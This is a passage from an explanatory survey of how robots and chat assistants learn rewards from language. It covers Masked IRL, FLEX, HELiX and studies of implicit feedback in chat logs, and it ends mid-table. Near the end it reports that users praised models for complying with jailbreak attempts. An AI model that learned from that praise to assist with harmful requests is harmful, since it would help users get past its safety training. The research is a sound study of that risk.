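*From Language to Goals* (Fu, Korattikara and colleagues, 2019) compared two ways for a robot that can recognise a fruit bowl to turn the command "go to the fruit bowl" into behaviour. A system that links the command directly to actions has to produce a different route in every house, whereas one that links it to a reward function only needs to detect a fruit bowl and can then find the route by practising.

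Fu and colleagues learned such a reward function by using inverse reinforcement learning on tasks in simulated houses, with ten demonstrations for each task. A neural network combined the command with images of the robot's surroundings and produced a score. Training adjusted the network until a robot that maximised the score would visit the same places as the demonstrations. The program needed a complete map of each house only during training.

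The dataset contained 1,413 tasks, 14 objects and 76 house layouts. Fu and colleagues held back 236 tasks with new combinations of objects and places in familiar houses, and another 173 in houses not used in training. The learned rewards transferred to both, while systems that mapped commands directly to actions did poorly. However, the robot has to practise in each new house before it can follow commands there, which Fu and colleagues acknowledge may take too long or be unsafe.

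The researchers also simplified the grounding in two ways. The commands came from a fixed grammar ("go to X" or "move X to Y"), and they deliberately left out directions such as "turn left", so every command named a whole task. The images were already divided into 61 labelled categories, so the network had to link the word "cup" to the category for cups but never had to recognise a cup in an ordinary picture.

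Pretrained language models have since made much of this learning unnecessary. A model trained on enough text already links "crook" to "thief" and "phone" to "electronic device", so a designer can ask it which features an instruction concerns. But the model works with text, so the designer first has to describe the robot's measurements in words, as in the next three systems. All three come from MIT and use similar tabletop scenes, so their results cover a narrow range of tasks.

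### Masked IRL and the meaning of "Stay away"

If a user guides a robot arm along a path that curves around a laptop and passes close to a person, the robot could conclude that it should avoid the laptop, stay near the person or move in curves. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses the user's words to choose between such explanations in four steps.

1. If the instruction is vague, GPT-5 clarifies it. The model receives a description of the scene, the instruction, the demonstrated path and the shortest path between the same two points. It then rewrites the instruction to explain how the two paths differ. If the demonstration leaves the laptop more room than the shortest path would, "Stay away" becomes "Stay away from the laptop". If several explanations fit, GPT-5 returns them all.
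2. GPT-4o marks what matters. The scene consists of 19 numbers: 12 for the position and rotation of the gripper, three each for the positions of the person and the laptop, and one for the height of the table. GPT-4o labels each number 1 (relevant to the instruction) or 0 (irrelevant). This list of labels is the mask.
3. A neural network learns a reward function that depends on the instruction. Training makes the demonstrated paths score well, and also penalises the network if changing an irrelevant number changes the score.
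4. The robot takes the path with the highest score.

In the first step, the shortest path plays the same role as the alternative utterances in the Rational Speech Acts model. The robot learns from the demonstration because the user could have taken an easier path.

The penalty in the third step is the masking loss. For each state s on a demonstrated path, it is

Σ_j (1 − m_j)·|r(s^(j)) − r(s)|

Here r is the learned reward, m_j is the label for number j, and s^(j) is the same state with a random amount between 0 and 1 added to number j. The factor (1 − m_j) removes the relevant numbers from the sum. The program sums the penalty over the states, multiplies it by λ (10 in simulation, 1 on the real robot) and adds it to the ordinary loss for failing to explain the demonstrations.

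For example, if the reward is a weighted sum, adding ε to number j changes the reward by |w_j|·ε. Since ε averages ½, the expected penalty is ½|w_j| per state. If the robot has wrongly given the person's position a weight of 3, the penalty is 1.5, or 15 after multiplying by λ = 10. The robot can explain the same path by the laptop's position without this penalty, so training shifts the weight there.

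A simpler method deletes every number that the mask marks as irrelevant. But if GPT-4o wrongly marks the laptop's position as irrelevant, no amount of demonstration data can restore it. The masking loss only penalizes using the position, so strong evidence from demonstrations can still outweigh a mistake in the mask. In the experiments, deletion worked well with perfect masks but poorly with GPT-4o's masks, especially when there were many demonstrations.

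Hwang and colleagues simulated users who could like, dislike or ignore each of five features, such as the distance to the laptop or the tilt of the mug. This gives 3⁵ − 1 = 242 preferences, leaving out the user who ignores everything. They measured how often the learned reward ranked the better of two paths higher. A version without masks, based on the method of Fu and colleagues, needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to reach a comparable score.

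To make vague instructions for the test, a program left out either the object ("Stay close") or the relation ("Table"). GPT-5 recovered the intended instruction 76.4% of the time. The next table gives the precision and recall of GPT-4o's masks. Precision is the share of the numbers marked relevant that were relevant, and recall is the share of the relevant numbers that the mask marked.

| Instruction | Precision | Recall |
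|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| Clarified by GPT-5 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Clear from the start | 0.79 | 1.00 |

GPT-4o marked far too much as relevant when the instruction was vague. Clarification removed much of the excess but slightly lowered recall, presumably because a wrong clarification points to the wrong object. Even with clear instructions, about a fifth of the numbers GPT-4o marked were irrelevant.

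With clarified instructions, Masked IRL chose the better path 21.4% more often than the version without masks did with vague instructions. The comparison is somewhat biased toward Masked IRL because Hwang and colleagues ran the clarification step five times and trained on the most accurate set of answers, which a robot in use could not identify. Each preference also concerned only one feature, so the test did not include a user who says "Stay away" and means both the laptop and the person.

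The prompts for the language models contain a good deal of hand-written grounding. They define distance from a person as horizontal distance and allow "away from the table" to mean height, so the language model did not have to work out from the user's behaviour how to measure "away".

In the real-robot experiment, two experts guided the arm through 1,200 demonstrations of 50 preferences assigned by the researchers. The robot then chose among recorded paths for preferences it had not trained on. With GPT-4o's masks, its regret, meaning how much worse its choice was than the best available path, was 44.8% lower than without masks. Perfect masks lowered it by 59.4%, so GPT-4o's mistakes eliminated about a quarter of the possible improvement.

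### Asking about what the demonstrations leave open

Masked IRL relies on the demonstration to show what the user wants. A person who concentrates on keeping a cup upright may forget about the laptop, and the cup then passes it at a different distance each time. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, model the probability of a demonstrated path τ as

P(τ) ∝ exp(Σ_i β_i·θ_i·φ_i(τ))

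Here φ_i(τ) is the total of feature i along the path, θ_i is how much the person cares about it, and β_i is how carefully they attended to it during the demonstration. The path depends only on the product β_i·θ_i. If the product is near zero, the robot cannot distinguish a person who does not care about the laptop from one who was not thinking about it, and more demonstrations of the same kind will not help.

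Their system therefore asks the user about features that were probably neglected. It finds them by calculating how much each feature varied across the first demonstrations and comparing this with simulated users who do or do not attend to that feature. When a feature varied a lot, the robot names it ("I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop") and requests demonstrations that focus on it. When it then learns the weights, it relies on the new demonstrations for the named feature and on the old ones for the rest.

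Some features vary because nobody cares about them, and asking about those would waste the user's time. In one simulation, the table also held an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker. GPT-5.2 first removed the features a typical person would consider unimportant. The system generally recovered the user's preferences with fewer extra demonstrations than one that asked about random features.

Twelve people then moved a physical robot arm by hand under three conditions. The robot either requested a demonstration without explanation, first performed the path it currently rated best, or named the feature it was uncertain about. An experimenter read the robot's lines aloud. Participants knew all four goals from the start: keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, and keep away from electronics and people. The researchers had chosen which feature the robot was missing, and the robot always named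 the right one, so the study tested whether asking about the missing feature helped, but not whether the robot could identify that feature.

Naming the feature improved the learned reward by an average of 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the other two conditions, the extra demonstrations made it worse, by 0.018 without an explanation and by 0.016 after the robot had shown its path. The difference was statistically significant, but it depended on how the robot used the demonstrations. When Merker and colleagues treated the demonstrations in all three conditions as if they focused on the missing feature, the differences between conditions were no longer significant. When they treated all demonstrations alike, even those that followed a named feature lowered the score by 0.017.

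Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from the robot knowing what the person was paying attention to, and less from a better demonstration. Asking is still useful, because otherwise the robot has no grounds for assuming where the person's attention was.

The study found no significant difference in workload. Five participants preferred the robot to name the feature, five preferred to see the robot's path, and two preferred no guidance. Some of those who liked seeing the path said it was easier to correct something concrete.

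The wording of the question also misled people. Some took "distance to the laptop" as a request to demonstrate a safe working distance, and moved closer than they had in the other conditions. Others kept as far away as they could. Across participants, the standard deviation of the distance rose from 0.062 without guidance to 0.137, even though everyone had heard that the robot should keep away from electronics. The question named the right feature but did not make clear what the robot needed to learn about it. Merker and colleagues suggest adding a picture of the intended behaviour, and asking whether a feature matters before requesting demonstrations.

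### Editing the list of features

Both of these systems use a fixed list of measurements, so neither can respond to a worry about a phone if the list has no entry for phones. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* presents FLEX, a system that lets corrections change the list. After each correction, GPT-4o makes up to three kinds of edit, always in the same order, and FLEX then sets the weights from demonstrations.

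In one test scenario, the robot is in a kitchen and measures only its distances to its destination and to a fridge. A user tells it, "Don't burn yourself on the stove."

1. ADD checks whether the existing features can explain the correction. They cannot, so it creates a feature for the distance to the stove.
2. GENERALIZE looks for the reason behind the correction and broadens the feature to match. The feature becomes the distance to heat sources, which also covers a kettle.
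3. MASK considers each feature in turn and removes those the task does not need. Here it removes the fridge.

The second step has to choose among the properties that the scene description lists for the stove: heat source, metal, stationary and appliance. The word "burn" points to heat. Choosing "appliance" would make the robot avoid the fridge as well, and choosing "metal" would leave out the kettle, which the description does not call metal.

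The researchers tested seven scenarios that required different combinations of the three edits. The table shows four of them, with scores from 0 (the worst possible path) to 1 (the best). All methods used GPT-4o.

| Method | Needs ADD | Needs GENERALIZE | Needs MASK | Needs all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only adds features | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Lists everything, then removes features | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
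| Rewrites the whole list in one prompt | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| FLEX | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

FLEX's individual steps also make errors. In a further test of 105 trials per step, ADD made the wrong edit 8.6% of the time, GENERALIZE 5.7% and MASK 3.8%. If these errors were independent, all three steps would be right for about 83% of corrections, and a series of five corrections would be error-free about 39% of the time. These figures overstate the practical effect, because some errors do not change the robot's path and a user can correct those that do.

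The errors that users cannot see are more worrying. The researchers give the example of a robot carrying coffee and a user who wants to protect all electronic devices.

1. The table holds only a bowl, and the user says, "Go near the bowl," wrongly believing that this matters. The robot adds a bowl feature.
2. A laptop appears. "Don't spill on my laptop" adds a laptop feature.
3. The bowl overlaps with the laptop, so the two features pull the arm in opposite directions. The user tells the robot to ignore the bowl, and it removes that feature.
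4. A phone overlaps with the laptop. The robot steers clear of both, and the user says, "Good, don't spill on my laptop."
5. Someone takes the laptop away. The robot has no feature for phones, so it carries the coffee too close to the phone. Only after another correction does it generalise from laptops to electronics.

In the fourth stage, the robot behaves correctly for the wrong reason, and praise cannot reveal this. The problem resembles the inseparable entities in Messenger, since the robot could not show which object it was avoiding until the two objects were separated. An owner at home might not notice the mistake until the robot had spilled coffee on the phone.

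Each of the 12 participants typed five corrections for FLEX and five for each of the first two methods in the table. They saw the robot's current path and the desired one side by side. They rated FLEX significantly higher than both alternatives for understanding what they wanted. They also rated it better at completing the task and avoiding unwanted changes than the method that only adds features. The live sessions took place in simulation because some of the alternatives moved the arm erratically. For the test with the real arm, the researchers combined the participants' corrections with demonstrations that experts had recorded separately.

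FLEX assumes that language shows which features matter but not how much. "Stay *even further* away from the laptop" therefore has no effect on the weights, even though its purpose is to change them. Conversely, the literal learner in the shape game could change the weights but not the list of features.

### Reward code that runs but measures the wrong thing

GPT-4o writes the features that FLEX adds as short programs. Other systems have language models write the entire reward function as code. Tayal and colleagues trace this approach to Eureka, in which a language model writes reward code, receives a summary of the training results and revises the code. With code of this kind, nobody has to predict every property a user might mention, which largely solves the problem of missing features as long as the robot has the data to calculate those properties.

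However, a program can run without measuring what the user meant, as the sample code in FLEX's prompts shows. At each moment, the code measures how far the arm is inside a margin of 0.4 around each matching object, then averages over the objects. If a laptop is the only matching object and the arm is 0.2 inside its margin, the feature is 0.2. Adding a phone at the far end of the table lowers the feature to 0.1, although the danger to the laptop is the same. A robot that also values a short route might then take one despite the risk to the laptop.

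The sample also returns zero if it finds no matching object. If the generated code searched for the exact word "electronics" but the scene description used "electronic", it would find no match, and the robot would run the program without errors while ignoring every device.

Feedback from training, as in Eureka, can reveal that a robot fails to learn from a reward function. If the robot learns perfectly from a reward function that the user never wanted, someone has to measure success separately to detect the problem. Formal work on language feedback assumes that the learner can already interpret the feedback.

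### Whether pretrained models have solved grounding

Large pretrained models have arguably mostly solved the problem of linking words to features. When instructions were clear, GPT-4o's masks included every relevant number, with no training on the task. FLEX scored 0.99 or higher in six of its seven scenarios. EMMA needed many games to learn twelve names, whereas a language model has already learned these names and their synonyms in pretraining. If someone has already described a robot's surroundings in text, the robot can now fairly easily find the entry that matches the user's words.

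But as Harnad warned, much of the difficulty lies in picking out what a symbol refers to, and the designers of these experiments did that when they wrote the text. Masked IRL receives the coordinates of an object labelled "laptop". FLEX receives a file that lists the laptop's position and the word "electronic", so it never has to find a laptop with a camera or decide whether an unfamiliar gadget is electronic. If the file described a smart speaker only as round and plastic, FLEX's feature for electronics would miss it. These experiments still depend on hand-written lists, as the shape game did, but the lists now describe objects instead of giving synonyms.

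The models are also less reliable than their best scores suggest. GPT-4o scored 1.00 on the simplest kitchen edit when FLEX divided up the work, but only 0.64 when it had to rewrite the whole list in one prompt. Tayal and colleagues cite a result in which leading language models reached only about 75% coverage when combining familiar elements under constraints. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

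Better language models will help less when a user's demonstrations leave out the relevant information. If the demonstrations do not show whether the user cares about the laptop, the robot can only rely on the model's prediction of what most people would want. That prediction is usually good for coffee and electronics, but FLEX's developers acknowledge that their system fails for personal or counterintuitive preferences. A user who wants the cup right beside the laptop, because that is where they drink their coffee, would have to say so, and the robot would have to follow that instruction over the model's prediction.

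## Proofs about when language feedback is enough to learn from

Whether an owner's corrections are enough to teach a robot to put their coffee beside the laptop depends on how much information the corrections contain and what the robot can do with it. Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Learning from Language Feedback*, set out conditions under which a learner is guaranteed to improve from text alone. They are a different group from the Xu and colleagues who studied unspoken preferences. A later version, *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, appeared at the machine learning conference ICML 2026.

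### Learning without seeing the reward

*LLF-Bench* (2023) introduced the basic setting, in which a learner acts and receives text instead of a numerical reward. Xu and colleagues gave it a mathematical form. In each round t, the learner takes an action A_t from a finite set and reads the feedback O_t. The action also earns a reward R_t between 0 and 1, but the learner never sees it. Only the researchers use the reward, to calculate the learner's regret over T rounds:

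Regret(T) = Σ_t (R_max − E[R_t])

R_max is the reward of the best action, and E[R_t] is the learner's expected reward in round t. If the average regret per round falls towards zero, the learner ends up choosing about as well as someone who knew the rewards from the start.

Suppose the learner bets on a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, and a teacher reports each result in words. Betting on heads earns 0.7 per round on average and betting on tails earns 0.3, so a learner that bets on tails ten times has a regret of 4.

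Each of the learner's hypotheses, written η, is a text that describes the problem completely enough to determine every action's reward and the feedback it would receive. For example, η could be "the coin lands heads 30% of the time". The reward mapping turns η into a reward function r_η, which here gives 0.3 for heads and 0.7 for tails. The hypothesis verifier checks η against feedback o on action a and returns a loss ℓ(a, o, η) between 0 and 1, which is 0 if η is consistent with the feedback.

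Xu and colleagues illustrate the verifier with a learner that summarises a story. A critic replies that the summary is mostly accurate but misses an important detail about the main character's motivation. Each hypothesis is a set of criteria for judging summaries. The verifier assigns a loss of 0 to criteria that require the motivation and a positive loss to criteria that ignore it. A language model could make this check.

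The guarantee rests on three assumptions.

1. The learner can compute the reward function r_η from any hypothesis η.
2. The learner can compute the verifier's loss ℓ(a, o, η).
3. Feedback is unbiased. Whichever hypothesis is true, no other hypothesis fits the feedback better on average: η ∈ argmin_η′ E[ℓ(a, O, η′)], where O is feedback on action a in a world where η is true.

The true hypothesis must also be among those the learner considers.

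Unbiased feedback can still be noisy. Suppose the coin's verifier computes loss as the squared difference between the result (1 for heads, 0 for tails) and the hypothesis's probability of heads. A report of heads gives the true hypothesis (70%) a loss of 0.09 and the false one (30%) a loss of 0.49, and a report of tails swaps the two losses. The average loss is 0.21 for the true hypothesis and 0.37 for the false one, so a long series of reports favors the true hypothesis even though a single report of tails favors the false one.

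Xu and colleagues do not require the learner to know how a teacher with given wishes would phrase feedback, because exact wording is difficult to predict. In the Rational Speech Acts models, by contrast, the learner reasons from such predictions.

### How much a piece of feedback can settle

Unbiased feedback can also be useless. If a teacher answers every action with random text, no hypothesis fits better than any other, so the third assumption holds but the learner learns nothing. Xu and colleagues introduce the transfer eluder dimension to measure how informative feedback is.

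Suppose the learner has tried actions a₁ to aₙ, and take two hypotheses, η and η′, where η′ is true. The excess loss of η on each action is how far its average loss exceeds the lowest that any hypothesis could achieve. A new action a depends on the earlier ones, at precision ε, if every pair of hypotheses with a total excess loss of at most ε² also agrees on the reward of a to within ε. So two hypotheses that past feedback fails to separate must predict nearly the same reward for a. Otherwise a is independent, and trying it could still surprise the learner. The transfer eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which every action is independent of those before it, at some precision of ε or coarser.

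In the coin example, the false hypothesis has an excess loss of 0.37 − 0.21 = 0.16 whichever bet the learner makes. This is the square of 0.4, the difference in a bet's reward between the two hypotheses. Average feedback on one bet therefore determines the value of both, and the dimension is 1 for any precision finer than 0.4.

Researchers already had an eluder dimension for learning from rewards. It has the same form, but uses the squared difference in reward where the new measure uses excess loss. Xu and colleagues call feedback reward-informative if there is a constant C such that

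(difference in reward)² ≤ C × (excess loss)

for every action and every alternative hypothesis. If feedback fails to separate two hypotheses under this condition, seeing the rewards would have failed too. The transfer eluder dimension, with the loss multiplied by C, is therefore never larger than the ordinary one. By this measure, learning from text that contains at least as much information as a score is no harder than learning from the score.

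Learning from language feedback can be much easier. In another example from the paper, the learner must find a hidden chain of reasoning and earns a reward of 1 only if every step is correct. The next table covers a chain of 5 steps (L) with 10 options each (S). It shows the order of the dimension and, in the last column, the most attempts a simple systematic strategy could need, including the correct one.

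| Feedback | Order of the dimension | With S = 10, L = 5 | Most attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole chain is right | S^L | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Position of the first wrong step | S × L | 50 | 46 |
| Correction of the first wrong step | L | 5 | 6 |
| All the correct steps | 1 | 1 | 2 |

With only "right" or "wrong" as feedback, the learner has to try the chains one by one. If it knows where the first error is, it can fix that step before moving on. It then makes at most nine wrong attempts per step, or 45 in all. With a correction, it makes at most one wrong attempt per step.

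Xu and colleagues match the four rows to the reward, hindsight-negative, hindsight-positive and future-positive feedback types in *LLF-Bench*. The match is loose, because hindsight-positive feedback in *LLF-Bench* explains what the learner did well, whereas feedback in the third row tells it what to do instead.

The order of the rows also depends on the learner facing the same problem every time, so that a complete demonstration leaves nothing to learn. The tourists in the mushroom game moved on to new patches, so descriptions often served them better. The remark about forgetting to carry the ten has no row in this table because the table assumes a fixed problem. The paper extends the analysis to problems that change from round to round, but the four results cover only the fixed case.

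The dimension can also exaggerate how hard a problem is. If rewards are arbitrary and the teacher always names the best action, the dimension has no upper limit, even though the learner only has to do what the teacher says. Xu and colleagues give this counterexample and leave finding a better measure as an open question. The demonstration in the table avoids the problem because only one chain is correct and every other chain gets no reward.

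### HELiX and its regret bound

Xu and colleagues designed the HELiX algorithm to show that problems with a finite dimension are solvable. It starts with every hypothesis and a random action, then repeats three steps.

1. It discards every hypothesis whose average loss so far exceeds that of the best one by more than a tolerance ε_t.
2. It checks whether some action is best under all the remaining hypotheses, and takes that action if there is one.
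3. If there is none, it finds the remaining hypothesis that promises the highest reward and takes the best action under it.

The second step lets the learner stop exploring once it knows what to do, even if it doesn't know how good the other actions are. The third step relies on optimism. The learner either gets the reward the hypothesis predicts or, if feedback on the action is informative, gets evidence against the hypothesis.

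The proof combines three facts. First, the true hypothesis very probably stays in the set, because it has the lowest average loss and the tolerance allows for noise. While it is there, the regret in a round cannot exceed the largest disagreement between the truth and a remaining hypothesis about the chosen action's reward. Finally, the dimension limits how many rounds can have a large disagreement. Together these give

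Regret(T) ≤ Õ(T^(3/4) · (log N)^(1/4) · √d)

Here d is the transfer eluder dimension, N is roughly the number of hypotheses the verifier can tell apart, and Õ omits constants and logarithmic factors.

The bound depends only weakly on the number of hypotheses N, and squaring N raises it by only about 19%. Average regret falls as T^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. When learning from rewards, the usual bound on total regret grows with √T, so halving the average takes only four times as many rounds. Xu and colleagues attribute their slower rate to assuming almost nothing about the verifier. They recover √T for a squared loss like the one in the coin example.

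With the constants from the full proof, the regret bound for 20 rounds is more than 70, even for the smallest possible N and a dimension of 1, although regret over 20 rounds can't exceed 20. Under the same favourable settings, the bound becomes useful only after about 8,000 rounds. Worst-case bounds are often this loose, and HELiX may do far better in practice, but the theorem can't explain its success in short games.

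### Battleship and Minesweeper

Nobody can list every text that might describe a game, so the practical version of HELiX uses a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to propose three hypotheses, each with a move. The model then rates every move under every hypothesis from 0 to 1. If one move has the top rating under all three hypotheses, HELiX plays it. Otherwise it plays the move with the highest rating under any hypothesis.

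In one Battleship transcript, the hypothesis was that a two-cell ship might lie near square A5. The model rated firing at A5 as 1.0, E5 as 0.3 and E2 as 0.1. But the game had no two-cell ship, only ships of five, four and three cells. Xu and colleagues rely on the model to propose hypotheses that fit the game's history, and this example suggests that it does not always do so.

The Battleship test used 20 layouts and allowed 20 shots in each. Sinking all three ships takes 12 hits, leaving room for eight misses. The learner's score, which it could not see, included half a point for hitting a ship without sinking it. In Minesweeper, the learner also had 20 turns and a hidden score. It earned 0.2 points for uncovering a safe square and 1 point for solving the game, and lost 0.2 for an invalid move.

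HELiX earned more reward in both games than a baseline in which the model proposed one hypothesis and one move. It also beat a version without the check for agreement. The best results came from a variant that broke ties by comparing moves with random ones. This penalises vague hypotheses such as "Fire a shot anywhere on the map", because every move looks equally good under them.

The gains had a cost. The table shows the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes.

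| Method | Battleship | Minesweeper |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 698,873 | 553,389 |
| HELiX without the agreement check | 3,151,173 | 2,538,838 |
| HELiX | 2,812,856 | 2,064,156 |

HELiX used about four times as many tokens as the baseline. The version without the agreement check used even more and scored lower, so using more tokens does not guarantee a higher score. But none of these comparisons let the simple baseline use as many tokens, for example by considering several moves and choosing one, so part of its deficit may come from using fewer tokens.

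Xu and colleagues ran a third game, Wordle, in which the learner guesses a secret five-letter word. They limited the feedback to the first wrong letter, as in the second row of the reasoning table. The model had ten guesses, and a learner without a dictionary could need 126, so the model depended heavily on already knowing English words. HELiX again did better than the baseline.

Game programs, rather than people, generated all of this feedback. The games are from *Training a Generally Curious Agent* (2025), where a typical Battleship message reads "Miss at D3. There is no ship in this co-ordinate", followed by a map of earlier shots. The message is true and literal, and it names the square. Minesweeper returns a partly uncovered map. The experiments therefore test how well a learner explores when feedback is easy to interpret.

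Xu and colleagues checked one consequence of the unbiasedness assumption, that the true hypothesis should stay in the set. They read ten Battleship games and found it among the model's proposals in about 96% of steps. The proposals in the published transcripts are hunches about a single ship, so the annotators presumably did not require a proposal to give the complete layout. The misses matter less here than they would in the theoretical algorithm, which never restores a discarded hypothesis, because the practical version proposes new ones every turn.

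### Whether human teachers satisfy the assumptions

The paper does not test its assumptions on human wording, so we can only infer that they apply to people. Unbiasedness is the best assumption to start with, because polite teachers can violate it.

In the earlier small model of a speaker describing a poem, which uses invented numbers, the speaker who cared equally about informing and being kind called a bad poem "bad" only 28% of the time. A blunt speaker, who cares only about informing, would do so 64% of the time.

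Suppose the learner wrote the poem and it is bad. The verifier uses a squared loss, as it did for the coin. It can take its probabilities from the literal listener, or from a listener who allows for politeness by working backwards from the kind speaker's choices.

| Teacher | Verifier | Average loss of "the poem is bad" (true) | Average loss of "the poem is good" (false) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | Literal | 0.17 | 0.57 |
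| Polite | Literal | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Polite | Allows for politeness | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| Blunt | Allows for politeness | 0.11 | 0.53 |

When the teacher is polite and the verifier interprets feedback literally, the false hypothesis fits the feedback better than the true one. More feedback will not help, because averaging removes noise but not bias. HELiX lowers its tolerance over time, and once the tolerance falls below 0.10, the algorithm will tend to discard the true hypothesis permanently.

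The framework doesn't require a literal verifier, and in this example a verifier that allows for politeness solves the problem with either teacher. But that verifier needs a reasonable idea of how the teacher talks. The learner seemed not to need this knowledge, because nobody had to tell it how teachers phrase their feedback, but unbiasedness makes it necessary after all. Milli and Dragan also found that a learner with a more sophisticated model of its teacher can do worse than a literal one, even with people who are trying to teach, so the last row doesn't show that allowing for politeness is always safe.

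A teacher can also be polite without being misleading. If a teacher calls every poem "interesting", the feedback is unbiased because it favors no hypothesis. But it is not reward-informative, because good and bad poems receive the same comment. The learner therefore learns nothing from it, though it is not led to the wrong answer as it would be by biased feedback.

### How much error the guarantee tolerates

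Xu and colleagues relax the assumptions to allow for small errors. A verifier may misjudge individual remarks as long as its mistakes cancel out on average. If they leave the true hypothesis's average loss above the minimum by up to Δ, the regret bound gains a term of order √Δ in every round. In the polite example, Δ is about 0.10 and √Δ about 0.3. That figure is approximate because the bound has hidden constants, but it is large when a round's regret can be at most 1. Because of the square root, reducing the extra term to a tenth requires reducing the verifier's bias to a hundredth.

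Errors in computing rewards have a more direct effect. If the learner's estimate of a reward can be wrong by up to δ, the bound grows by up to 2δ per round. Grounding matters here because a robot has to know whether a socket is in the kitchen to compute the reward of charging there under "avoid the kitchen". Under the first assumption, the robot already has this knowledge, but in the robot experiments designers supplied much of it by hand. A slightly inaccurate distance might produce a small δ, but mistaking a phone for a coaster could make a dangerous path look safe, and an error that large would make the bound too loose to be useful.

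The relaxations do not cover cases where the true hypothesis is missing from the set, as happens when a learner has no feature for what its owner wants. Hypotheses written as text are less limited than a fixed list of features, because text can easily express a preference such as "keep out of the kitchen while I'm in it". But the language model still has to generate that hypothesis. HELiX considered only three hypotheses at a time in these games, and an unusual preference may never be one of them.

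HELiX would also have trouble detecting the gap. Its first step compares each hypothesis with the best one available, so a hypothesis that fits badly can survive if the others fit worse. If the surviving hypotheses agree on an action, the second step takes it, and Xu and colleagues prove that this agreement lasts. That prevents wasted exploration when the true hypothesis is in the set, but if it is missing, the learner could settle permanently on the wrong socket while its owner continues to complain. A designer could add an alarm for when even the best hypothesis has a high loss, although a polite owner's complaints might not trigger it.

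Human teachers also adapt to the learner. The basic framework assumes that feedback depends only on the current action and the true hypothesis, so repeating an action should bring the same range of comments. But teachers in the shape game adjusted to their learners' progress, so the same move could get an explanation early on and "good job" later. Xu and colleagues describe a more general version in which feedback can follow any pattern, including a deliberately unhelpful one, but they leave guarantees for it to future work.

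## Records of deployed assistants and training on what users say next

Someone who asks a chat assistant for a plot and then writes "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" is requesting a change and also reporting a fault in the first plot. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) uses this message as an example of implicit feedback, where a user's ordinary next message is treated as evidence about the previous response, even though the user is not trying to teach anything. Chat assistants receive enormous numbers of these messages, so a learner that could use them would need far fewer people to label its training data. Unlike laboratory tests of indirect speech acts, however, conversation logs do not include the correct interpretation of each message.

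### What users' next messages contain

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, divided implicit feedback into praise ("Great job!") and four kinds of negative feedback.

- Rephrasing: the user words the request differently to get a better response.
- Make aware without correction: the user says that the response was wrong and nothing more.
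- Make aware with correction: the user also says how to put it right.
- Ask for clarification: the user asks for information that the response left out.

The message about the y-axis probably belongs in the last category. The categories show how much a complaint reveals about the fault, but not how widely the correction applies, for instance whether this user wants labels on every plot.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues extracted more than 170,000 pieces of feedback from conversation logs and found that training on them was useful. Liu and colleagues re-examined this approach with two public collections of conversations. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous language models, so many of its users were testing the models rather than trying to get something done. WildChat, which is closer to everyday use, comes from a service that gave people free access to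 OpenAI's GPT models in exchange for their conversations.

Liu and colleagues labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations, whereas the earlier hand-made labels covered only selected messages. The second user message contained feedback in 43 of 74 LMSYS conversations and 30 of 34 WildChat ones. From the fifth message onwards, 109 of 111 messages contained feedback, very little of it praise. Long conversations are not typical, however, because users who got a good answer the first time had less reason to continue. The later messages therefore come disproportionately from people who were still dissatisfied.

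Two of the researchers independently labelled about half of the conversations. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect), was 0.70 on whether a message contained feedback and 0.74 on whether it was positive, negative or neither. It fell to 0.60 when they also had to name the kind of negative feedback.

Hand-labelling a million conversations is impractical, so Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini look for feedback. On the fully labelled conversations, 61.1% of the messages it flagged contained feedback (its precision), and it found 35.9% of the messages that did (its recall). By the paper's counts, about 67% of the messages in this test contained feedback. Flagging every message would therefore have scored higher on both measures, with a precision of about 67% and a recall of 100%.

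Even these figures are uncertain, because the paper reports 41.6% accuracy for deciding whether there was feedback but 55.4% for the harder choice between positive, negative and none. Any correct answer to the harder question also answers the easier one correctly, so the two figures cannot come from the same messages scored in the same way. A newer model would probably detect feedback better, but much of the training research below relies on automatic labels of this general kind.

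### Praise for harmful answers

The simplest way to learn from logs is to make praised responses more likely and criticised ones less likely. One problem, which Liu and colleagues found by reading requests that had led to praise, is that users tended to praise the model for not refusing an improper request. The researchers had sampled 1,000 of these requests from each dataset, along with 1,000 that had led to complaints and 1,000 at random. The requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than the others.

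In LMSYS, the requests that led to praise scored lowest for quality (0.18, compared with 0.31 for random requests). Many were attempts at jailbreaking, in which a user tries to get a model to ignore its safety training, and the praise encouraged the model to continue. A learner that treated this praise as a sign of a good answer would learn to help with harmful tasks. In WildChat, the requests that led to praise scored slightly higher than random ones, perhaps because those users were thanking the model for good answers to hard questions.

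These comparisons depend on the automatic detector, which was right about praise only 26% of the time on the fully labelled conversations. The samples therefore probably contain many messages that were not praise, which could hide a larger difference. The jailbreaking examples are stronger evidence because the researchers read them.

Refusals made up less than 3% of responses in every group, so users were not mostly complaining about refusals, which would have created the opposite problem. Liu and colleagues therefore concentrated on negative feedback.

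### Rewriting the response that drew the complaint

A complaint can show both that a response was bad and what was wrong with it. To test whether knowing what was wrong helps, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write two replacements for each criticised response. It wrote one from the original request alone, and the other after also seeing the old response and the user's complaint. A reward model, a program trained to score responses, then compared the versions, either with or without seeing the complaint.

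The table shows how often the first response in each comparison won, in per cent.

| Comparison | LMSYS, complaint shown to scorer | LMSYS, complaint hidden | WildChat, complaint shown | WildChat, complaint hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
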